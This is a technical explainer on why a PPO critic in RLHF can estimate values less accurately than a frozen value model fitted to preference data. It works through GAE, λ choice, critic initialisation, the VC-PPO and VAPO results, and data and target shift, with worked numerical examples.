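# Why a PPO critic can estimate values less accurately than a model fitted to preference data

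## Value functions, critics and preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with the last step, also relies on a value model, which predicts the final score of a partly written answer. PPO trains its own value model, called the critic, alongside the language model, using the answers the language model is writing at the time.

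Developers can also fit a value model to the preference data before reinforcement learning starts and then keep it fixed. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model, called the global value model, with a PPO critic whose training signal came from the same preference data, and reports that the global value model is more accurate. The paper attributes this to the critic's coupling to one particular language model. The critic fits that model's returns while the model keeps changing, whereas a value model fitted to a broad set of preferences isn't tied to any particular model. Whether this explanation holds depends a good deal on which of two meanings of "accurate" is used, since they can give different results.

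### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the state, $s_t$, is the prompt plus the partial answer, here called a prefix. The action, $a_t$, is the next token, and the policy, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the language model. Only the choice of token is random, because the new prefix is always the old prefix with that token added to the end. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* describes both this token-level view and a coarser one, in which the whole answer is a single action. The coarser view has no partial answers to evaluate, so the question of how to train a critic on prefixes arises only in the token-level view.

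The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step except the last, when the finished answer $y$ receives a score $r(x, y)$. That score might come from a program that checks a sum, or from a model trained on human preferences. The return is the total reward from a given step to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lets a designer weight early rewards above late ones. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF for language models normally uses $\gamma = 1$, because the goal is to improve the answer as a whole. With no discount and no intermediate rewards, the return from any prefix of an answer is that answer's final score.

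The value of a prefix is the expected return if a stated policy writes the rest:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid s_t \,\right]$$

The superscript in V^π denotes the policy, and the value of a prefix depends on which policy continues it. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the prefix is "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 ×", with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If policy A reaches the correct answer from this prefix 2 times in 10 and policy B does so 6 times in 10, the prefix has value 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. Both values are correct for their respective policies. The reward for a finished answer doesn't depend on the policy, because "408" is correct whichever policy wrote it.

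Two more quantities follow. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return if the policy writes token $a_t$ next and then carries on as usual. The advantage, $A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$, is the action value minus the value of the prefix, so it measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice there:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) = V^{\pi}(s_t) + A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$$

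To put numbers on these, suppose the right next token is "4", and any other token ruins the answer. After "4", both policies finish correctly 8 times in 10, with slips in the final addition accounting for the rest. The policies differ only in how often they write the "4": A does so a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time, which gives back the values 0.2 and 0.6. The action value of "4" is 0.8 under both. Its advantage is 0.6 under A and only 0.2 under B, since B was probably going to write it anyway. Advantages drive the training. A policy-gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

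$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

so that tokens with positive advantage become more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

No program can check whether a condolence letter is good, so for open-ended tasks the final score has to come from people. People are better at comparing answers than at scoring them, so the standard dataset consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$.

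The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's actual choice:

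$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the formula gives the observed choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

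The loss also constrains the reward model only on finished answers. *From r to Q*, which works out the token-level theory in detail, assumes that both answers in a pair start from the same prompt and run to the end-of-sequence token. The extra layer usually reads the network's internal state at that final token, and training doesn't constrain its output partway through an answer. A reward model would still return a number for the prefix "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 ×", but it would be scoring the prefix as a complete reply, and a poor one, rather than predicting how good the finished answer will be.

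A value model has to predict the expected return at every token. That return depends on the policy that will write the rest of the response, and the text doesn't identify that policy. On this basis, Lambert distinguishes value functions, which predict the expected return at each point and learn by regression, from reward models, which give one quality score per sequence and learn from comparisons.

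An outcome reward model, a type common in mathematical reasoning, predicts at every token whether the finished answer will be correct, so its output looks just like a value model's. Lambert distinguishes the two mainly by their training data. Outcome reward models train offline on fixed labels, while value functions train on fresh answers from the current policy. A value model fitted to preference data produces a value model's outputs but trains offline on fixed labels, as an outcome reward model does.

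### The four models in PPO

A standard PPO setup for RLHF keeps four models in play, all of them usually large language models or close copies of one.

| Model | Takes in | Gives out | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | a prefix | a probability for each next token | changes |
| Reference model | a prefix | the same, from a copy of the policy made before PPO | fixed |
| Reward model | a prompt and a finished answer | one score | fixed |
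| Critic | a prefix | a predicted return | changes |

In each training iteration, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model recomputes the probability of every token so that the training code can penalize the policy for drifting too far from where it started. The critic needs a single pass over each answer to predict a return at every position. Generalized advantage estimation then computes an advantage for each token from the rewards and the critic's predictions. PPO updates the policy with a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value on one batch. It updates the critic by regression towards the returns from that batch.

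PPO uses a critic, even though the reward model already scores the answers, because updates based on raw scores are noisy. Policy A's answers from the example prefix, for instance, earn 1 or 0 more or less by chance. Subtracting a baseline, the return expected from that prefix, can make the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. Lambert notes that the average direction stays the same for any baseline that depends only on the prefix and not on the token chosen. The critic's prediction is a learned baseline of this kind.

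In the common implementation, the training code subtracts the drift penalty from the reward token by token, so rewards before the last token are no longer exactly zero, and the critic learns to predict the return after the penalty. A reward model's score includes no such deduction. A PPO critic and a value model fitted to raw preference scores would therefore have slightly different targets even if the policy had stopped changing.

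The reward model stays fixed so that the policy has a stable objective. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain that the critic cannot stay fixed because it estimates the return under the current policy, and changes to the policy alter both its answers and their expected return. If policy A is the language model early in training and policy B is the same model later on, the right prediction for the example prefix has moved from 0.2 to 0.6, and PPO has to retrain the critic to keep up. Huang and colleagues attribute the critic's lower accuracy to this need to track the policy, which the textbook account treats as the critic's purpose.

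Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and similar methods drop the critic. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. These methods avoid training a second model, but they lose the critic's value estimates for each token, so every token in an answer normally gets the same advantage.

### Two meanings of "accurate"

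One test of a value model is whether it ranks finished answers as people do. The tester scores both answers in preference pairs that were not used in training. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, and guessing gets 50%. A value model produces a number at every token, so the tester must first reduce each answer's values to one number. Huang and colleagues average the values over the answer, and also try various percentiles. The definition of pair accuracy doesn't involve a policy, so the answers can come from any model or from a person.

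The other test is whether the value model predicts what the current policy will in fact earn from a prefix. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, but repeated sampling approximates it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, hold a policy fixed, collect prefixes from its answers, have the same policy finish each prefix $n$ times, and average the final rewards:

$$\widehat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r^{(i)}$$

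The value model's error is the mean absolute difference between its predictions and these averages, over all sampled prefixes. A model that outputs 0.6 for the multiplication prefix is exactly right if the current policy is B and off by 0.4 if it is A.

A model can rank answers correctly but estimate their rewards poorly, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two finished answers have true rewards of 0.55 and 0.50. A model that scores them 5 and 3 ranks them correctly, but its estimates are far off. If another model scores them 0.50 and 0.55, it ranks them in the wrong order even though each estimate is off by only 0.05. Rescaling could in principle fix the first model's estimates, since part of the problem is that preference scores have no fixed zero or unit.

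Averaging a critic's values over tokens can rank a preference pair wrongly even if the critic knows the current policy's expected return at every prefix exactly, and rescaling the values would not fix this. A rejected answer may begin well and go wrong near the end. Most of its prefixes deserve high values, because the current policy would usually have finished them properly. The preferred answer may take an unusual route that the current policy tends to get wrong. Its early prefixes then deserve low values, even though the person or model that wrote the answer finished it well. As a result, the rejected answer can have the higher average.

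PPO's formulas use the value under the current policy, because they define a token's advantage relative to what that policy would otherwise earn. Huang and colleagues measured pair accuracy and concluded from it that their model "more effectively estimates response state values" than the critic does. Pair accuracy measures ranking, so this claim about values needs separate evidence.

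## How PPO trains the critic together with the policy

In every training iteration, PPO refits the critic to the policy's latest answers and updates the policy using the critic's predictions. An error in either model can therefore spread to the other. How far it spreads depends mainly on the critic's initial weights and the parameter λ in generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Bad settings can ruin the critic even if the policy hardly changes.

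### One iteration, step by step

At the start of each iteration, the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a batch of answers with its parameters held fixed. The reward model's score for a finished answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $r(x, y)$.

The training code converts the score into a reward for every token, subtracting the penalty for drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x, y)$$

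The score is added only at the last token, $T$, but the penalty applies at every token. It is called the KL penalty because the log ratios in an answer add up, on average, to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The coefficient β sets its strength. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, used β = 0.05 on a chat model with 7 billion parameters and found the penalty critical to stable training. At that setting, the penalty lowers the reward for a token by about 0.035 points if the policy gives the token twice the probability that the reference model does.

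The value that the critic has to predict therefore includes the penalty:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} \;\middle|\; s_t \right]$$

As the policy drifts from the reference model, these values tend to fall, even if its answers keep earning the same scores. Lambert notes, however, that some algorithms, including GRPO, put the penalty in the policy's loss instead of the reward, and that many reasoning projects drop it. A critic trained without the penalty in the reward predicts only the score.

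GAE starts from the change in the critic's prediction, $V_\psi$, after each token. With the token's reward added, this is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\psi(s_{t+1}) - V_\psi(s_t)$$

The value after the last token is zero. GAE adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, giving later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

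Policy A from the multiplication example shows what λ does. The prefix has value 0.2, and the right next token, "4", raises it to 0.8. For simplicity, assume that the critic is exact, the rest of the answer is one token, and there is no KL penalty. The error at "4" is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The next error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the answer is correct and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 if it is wrong. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage of "4" is always 0.6. With λ = 1, it is 0.8 after a success and −0.2 after a failure, which also averages 0.6 because the policy succeeds 8 times in 10 after "4". When the critic is exact, a low λ therefore reduces noise without biasing the estimate.

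PPO now updates the policy. It compares the new probability of each token with its probability when the policy wrote the answer:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximizes the clipped objective

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

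Policy A started with a probability of 0.25 for "4", so with a typical ε of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.30. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one. Clipping limits the size of a step but not its direction, so if the advantage has the wrong sign, the token's probability still moves the wrong way. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch. With only one step, the ratio is still 1 when PPO computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect.

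The critic's update uses the same batch. As *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) sets out, the usual regression target is the advantage estimate plus the critic's own earlier prediction:

$$Y_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{V}(\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\psi(s_t) - Y_t\big)^2$$

Some implementations clip this loss too, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) treats plain regression and clipping as alternatives. In the version Lambert gives, the code also computes the loss for a prediction confined to within $\varepsilon_v$ of its old value, and uses whichever loss is larger:

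$$\mathcal{L}^{V}_{\text{clip}}(\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big[\big(V_\psi - Y_t\big)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_\psi, V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon_v, V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon_v) - Y_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Once a prediction has moved $\varepsilon_v$ towards its target, the loss goes flat. This keeps one noisy batch from moving the critic too far, but it also slows corrections. With $\varepsilon_v$ = 0.2, a critic that starts 2 points too low needs roughly ten batches to correct the error, even if every target is exact.

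PPO then discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new answers.

### Coupling in both directions

The critic trains only on prefixes from the policy's own answers, and the correct value of each prefix also depends on the policy. If an update raises the probability of "4" from 0.25 to 0.30, the value of the example prefix rises from 0.20 to 0.24, so the critic's latest targets are slightly out of date by the end of the iteration.

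The critic also affects the policy, because its predictions help determine the sign of each advantage, which determines whether PPO makes a token more or less likely. With λ below 1, the critic tends to correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. If it overestimates the value of the prefixes that follow a token, PPO makes that token more common, so later batches contain more of those prefixes and regression lowers the predictions. If it underestimates their value, PPO makes the token rarer, and the critic gets less of the data that would correct the error.

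Developers often give the critic a higher learning rate to help it keep up with the policy. In *VAPO*, a ByteDance paper on PPO for mathematical reasoning, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set the critic's rate at twice the policy's for this reason. Zheng and colleagues set it at about 3.3 times the policy's.

In other areas of reinforcement learning, the policy and the critic often share most of one network. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as common practice for agents that work from images. Features learned for one task can help with the other, but the two losses may pull the shared weights in different directions or by very different amounts. Training a shared network also requires a single combined objective, which *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (2021)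 describes as the policy objective, a value error with coefficient $c_1$, and an entropy bonus with coefficient $c_2$ that encourages varied actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 \mathcal{L}^{V} + c_2 S$$

The standard four-model setup for language models avoids this conflict by making the critic a separate network. The critic and policy still depend on each other, because the critic gets its data and targets from the policy and the policy gets its advantages from the critic.

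### How critic error reaches the policy

Let $e(s) = V_\psi(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$ be the critic's error at a prefix. To find out what this error does to an advantage estimate, average $\hat{A}_t$ over all the ways the policy might finish the answer after token $a_t$. If the critic were exact, every temporal-difference error after the first would average zero, because the expected return neither rises nor falls on average as the policy follows its own probabilities. With an inexact critic, the errors at successive prefixes partly cancel, which leaves

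$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t, a_t\big] = A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) \;-\; e(s_t) \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

The term $-e(s_t)$ is the critic's error at the current prefix, before the policy has chosen a token. It is the same for every token the policy might choose, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged, because

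$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the example, an exact critic gives "4" an average advantage of 0.6 and every wrong token −0.2. If the critic had predicted 0.7 for the prefix instead of 0.2, and λ were 1, the advantages would be 0.1 and −0.7. The gap is 0.8 either way, and on average only the gap affects the update. The individual updates do become noisier, because most tokens now get pushed down hard and the imbalance cancels only over many samples. (Clipping makes the cancellation approximate once the policy has moved away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.)

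The last term contains the critic's errors at later prefixes, which depend on the token chosen. At λ = 1 the term is zero, so critic error adds variance to the policy gradient but no bias. At any lower λ, the term generally biases the gradient. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced GAE, also states that λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate, and that λ = 1 introduces no bias with any value function but has high variance.

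The size of the bias depends on how many tokens remain in the answer. Suppose the critic is right about what follows the wrong tokens but underestimates every prefix after "4" by 0.5, with λ = 0.95. If 10 more tokens follow, about 40% of the error reaches the advantage, and the gap between "4" and the wrong tokens shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6. If the policy instead checks its working and writes 100 more tokens, over 99% of the error reaches the advantage, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. A somewhat larger underestimate would make the gap negative, and PPO would then train the policy away from the correct token. An error of the same size after every candidate token would mostly cancel, provided the answers were of similar length.

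### How the final reward fades

Leaving out the KL penalty, the final score enters $\hat{A}_t$ only through the last temporal-difference error, which has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. The weight shrinks quickly with distance from the end of the answer:

| Tokens from the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻²² | 0.00004 | 1 |

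For the policy's update, a tiny weight is harmless if the critic is accurate, since the critic's predictions at nearby prefixes already carry the information about the likely outcome. The critic's own training is more vulnerable. Substituting the GAE formula into the regression target gives

$$Y_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, r(x, y) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+l})$$

At λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens from the end, 0.6% of the target comes from the actual outcome and 99.4% from the critic's own predictions at later prefixes. Using predictions as targets is called bootstrapping. Evidence about outcomes can still reach the early part of an answer, but only over many rounds of training, because each target depends mostly on predictions from the next 20 tokens or so. If the critic's starting predictions are badly wrong, many of those rounds train it on its own errors. At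 λ = 1, the target is the score the answer received.

### Where the critic starts

Developers usually start the critic from a copy of the reward model, because both models read text and output one number, and the reward model has already learned a good deal about what people prefer. However, reward-model training constrains the output only at the end of a finished answer. Alternatively, developers can start from the supervised model, which is the language model after fine-tuning on example answers, and add an output layer with random weights.

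Zheng and colleagues tried both on their chat model and found that PPO converged to similar results. They also trained the critic alone, before any policy updates, until its prediction loss was close to zero. This made later training steadier, and they recommend it as a general replacement for gradually increasing the learning rate. In their experiments, the starting weights mattered mostly for stability in the early steps.

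The starting weights mattered far more for long reasoning problems. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, where the model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. They used standard PPO with λ = 0.95, no KL penalty, and a critic copied from a reward model. A program scored each final answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its test scores fell.

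Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. Zheng and colleagues trained on ordinary chat prompts, and their KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point while the critic improved. The mathematics runs used neither ordinary chat prompts nor a KL penalty.

### VC-PPO

Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to two faults in the critic, the first of which they call value initialization bias. The checking program's score doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, so the shortening had to come from the advantages. When they plotted the advantages against position in the answer, the earliest tokens had the largest positive ones. They explain that a reward model gives low scores to text that looks unfinished. A critic copied from it predicts low values early in an answer and higher values later, so almost every token seems to improve the answer, and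 these apparent improvements add up over its length.

Their diagnosis of the starting weights is convincing, but they don't fully explain how high early advantages lead to short answers. By the baseline argument, raising the advantage of every possible token at a prefix by the same amount doesn't change the average policy update. The critic's errors at later prefixes are a more likely cause. The critic predicts higher values for prefixes where the answer looks closer to finished, and at λ = 0.95 those predictions make up nearly all of the advantage, so PPO would favour tokens that bring the answer closer to an end.

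The other fault is reward decay, the fading described above. Yuan and colleagues add that training the critic on targets built from its own predictions tends to be unstable, whereas training it on observed returns is ordinary supervised learning. They also question whether the critic needs a low λ. The default of 0.95 comes from simulated robotics and Atari games, where rewards build up over many steps and returns are very noisy, whereas a language model's answer usually gets a single score at the end.

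Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

- **Value pretraining.** Before the policy starts learning, the team freezes it, has it write answers continuously, and trains the critic on the observed returns with λ = 1. The loss drops quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and then more slowly as it learns which tokens help.
- **Separate λ values.** During PPO, the critic's targets use λ = 1 and the policy's advantages use a lower value, 0.95 by default.

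The paper offers a proof that any value function can be used in the policy's advantages without adding bias, whatever λ it was trained with. The proof removes only the baseline term, and the critic's predictions at later prefixes remain in the formula. The claim therefore holds when the policy's λ is 1, but at lower values an inaccurate critic still biases the gradient. The critic and the policy can still use different λ values, since an accurate critic causes no bias regardless of how it was trained.

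The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per problem, the results were as follows:

| Method | Correct on a single attempt (%) | Solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 |

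With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME in single attempts and GRPO scored 38.9%. The paper's introduction reports a gain over standard PPO from 5.6% to 49.0%, but standard PPO's score comes from a shorter limit. VC-PPO scored 41.9% at that limit, which is the fairer comparison. Its advantage over GRPO was mostly limited to AIME. GRPO scored slightly higher on graduate-level science questions, 49.4% to 48.8%, and the two scored nearly the same on programming problems.

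Yuan and colleagues ran ablations, removing or varying one component at a time, and the results support some parts of the diagnosis better than others. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy scored 20.6 on single attempts when the critic had 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 when it had 100, and 25.1 when it had 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps. They also say that removing pretraining altogether hurts performance, but their results table doesn't include a run without it.

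The run without separate λ values is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report which λ that run used. The run's AIME and science scores are identical to those of another run in which the critic and the policy both used λ = 1. If the two runs had the same settings, the 12-point loss came from noisy policy updates and isn't evidence about reward decay in the critic's targets.

The last ablation kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied the policy's λ:

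| Policy's λ | Correct on a single attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.00 | 29.4 |

The policy did worst at λ = 1, where the critic can't bias the policy gradient. At lower λ, relying partly on the critic's predictions reduced noise more than enough to offset any bias they introduced, so the jointly trained critic was accurate enough to be useful despite any errors. This evidence is indirect because the team judged the critic by the policy's test scores and didn't compare its predictions with repeated-sampling estimates.

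### What VAPO added

*VAPO* keeps both changes from VC-PPO and adds five more, most of them borrowed from other methods and aimed at the policy's update. Its new contribution for the critic's role is a policy λ that depends on the length of the answer, $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so a token's advantage always depends mainly on about the next 5% of the answer's length. At the start of a long answer, the final score still has a direct weight of only about two billionths, so for most of the answer the policy's training signal comes from the critic.

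*VAPO* reports an average score of 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, starting from a Qwen model with no supervised fine-tuning, and three repeat runs all peaked at 60 or 61. DAPO, a strong method without a critic, had reached 50. The paper also reports a run without value pretraining, which is missing from VC-PPO's table. The same collapse occurred, and the score peaked at about 11. Without separate λ values, the score was 33, which the paper attributes to the decay of the reward signal. With a fixed policy λ, it was 45, and standard PPO scored 5.

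In both ByteDance projects, the critic trained alongside the changing policy throughout policy training. VC-PPO raised the single-attempt score from 5.6 to 41.9 by changing only the critic's preparation and the λ values, so developers could fix much of standard PPO's failure there without giving up joint training. Researchers who find a PPO critic less accurate than a frozen value model need to rule out problems with critic preparation and λ before they attribute the difference to the policy's changes.

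## How the critic's data and targets shift as the policy changes

Even with good starting weights and a suitable λ, a critic has to predict the returns of a policy that PPO keeps changing. This problem, often called "distribution drift", involves two separate changes. As the policy learns, it writes different answers, so the critic trains on different prefixes. The policy also becomes more or less likely to finish a given prefix well, so the correct value of that prefix changes. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) describes both changes as general features of PPO, in games and robotics as much as in language.

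### Data shift and target shift

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of prefix $s$ among all the prefixes in policy π's answers. The critic's expected squared error on that policy's own answers is

$$E(\psi, \pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big(V_\psi(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big)^2$$

The policy enters this formula through both the weights $d_\pi$ and the correct values $V^\pi$. If the policy changes from π to π′ while the critic stays the same, the change in error splits exactly into two parts:

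$$E(\psi, \pi') - E(\psi, \pi) = \underbrace{\sum_s \big[d_{\pi'}(s) - d_\pi(s)\big]\big(V_\psi(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big)^2}_{\text{data shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\Big[\big(V_\psi(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)\big)^2 - \big(V_\psi(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{target shift}}$$

This small example counts only one prefix per answer. Half of the policy's answers pass through the multiplication prefix, which has value 0.2, but the critic predicts 0.3. The other half use a different method and pass through a prefix with value 0.5, which the critic predicts exactly. The expected squared error is 0.005. Later in training, 80% of answers use the multiplication prefix and its value has risen to 0.6, but the critic still predicts 0.3. The error is now 0.072. The data shift adds 0.003 because the prefix with the error has become more common. Nearly all of the increase comes from the target shift,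 which adds 0.064 because the critic is now 0.3 too low instead of 0.1 too high.

Data shift can be harmless. It reduces the critic's error if the policy moves towards prefixes whose values the critic already predicts well, and it would not affect a critic that was right about every prefix. Target shift causes errors even in a critic that predicted the old policy's values perfectly, because those predictions are wrong for the new policy wherever the values have changed.

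A single policy update can shift both the critic's data and its targets, at different points in an answer. When PPO makes the "4" more likely, prefixes that include it become more common, though their values stay the same. The value of the prefix just before the "4" rises, even though that prefix appears as often as before. Values can change the most at early prefixes, where the policy has the most tokens left to choose. The value at the prompt is the policy's average score, which PPO is designed to raise.

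That rise can be large. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, used standard PPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 54.3% to 78.8%. A critic whose predictions stayed fixed at the starting model's success rate on each of those problems would have ended up about 0.25 too low on average.

### What a lagging critic does to the policy

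Suppose the policy's success rate from the multiplication prefix has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, but the critic's prediction has only reached 0.3. With λ = 1 and no KL penalty, the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction:

| | Exact critic (0.6) | Lagging critic (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage after a success | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Advantage after a failure | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Average advantage | 0 | 0.3 |
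| Average squared advantage | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Advantages are measured relative to the policy's average result, so they should average zero. With the lagging critic they average 0.3, which gives successes too much credit and failures too little blame. By the baseline argument, this offset leaves the average update unchanged, but it adds noise. The average squared advantage is a rough measure of the update's noise. It would be 0.60 with no critic, 0.33 with the lagging critic and 0.24 with an exact one, so even this badly lagging critic provides three quarters of the possible noise reduction.

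Some of the offset may not affect the policy. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a common variant of PPO that subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. At λ = 1, if the critic were 0.3 too low at every prefix, the subtraction would remove the whole error, so only differences in lag between prefixes would matter.

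Those differences can cause more harm when λ is below 1. Suppose the policy is choosing between two tokens. Token X leads to a prefix whose value has risen to 0.6, but the critic still predicts 0.3. Token Y leads to a prefix worth 0.4, which the critic predicts correctly. At λ = 0, the comparison between the tokens' advantages depends only on these predictions, so Y looks better by 0.1 although X is better by 0.2. PPO then trains the policy to choose X less often, so the critic corrects its prediction more slowly. At λ = 1, the comparison depends on actual outcomes, so X has the higher advantage on average.

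The size of the lag depends on the relative speeds of the two models. In a simple model, the true value rises by $g$ in each iteration and the critic then closes a fraction $\kappa$ of the gap. The lag settles at

$$\text{lag} = \frac{g}{\kappa}$$

If the true value rises by 0.01 per iteration and the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and that value each time, its estimate stays about 0.1 behind. If it closed only a thirtieth of the gap, it would stay about 0.3 behind. Once the policy stops improving, the lag shrinks towards zero.

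A higher learning rate for the critic would raise κ, but it would also make the predictions noisier. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) shows that, at a given prefix, the expected squared gradient for the critic's last layer is proportional to the squared prediction error plus the variance of the return. In the lag example, the squared error is 0.09 and the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome with a 60% success rate is 0.24, so almost three quarters of the expected squared gradient comes from noise. That share grows as the critic improves. The critic's estimate has to average over many answers before it reflects a rise in value, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime.

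The order of operations adds at least one iteration of delay. In *T1* (2026), which describes PPO training for agents that work in a computer terminal, the critic trains first in each step, but the advantages use values computed before that update, when the critic had not yet trained on the current batch. This delay is deliberate, because a critic already fitted to the batch's outcomes would partly cancel them out of the advantages. Asynchronous systems add further delay, which Besta and colleagues call bounded staleness, because the policy learns from answers written by slightly older versions of itself.

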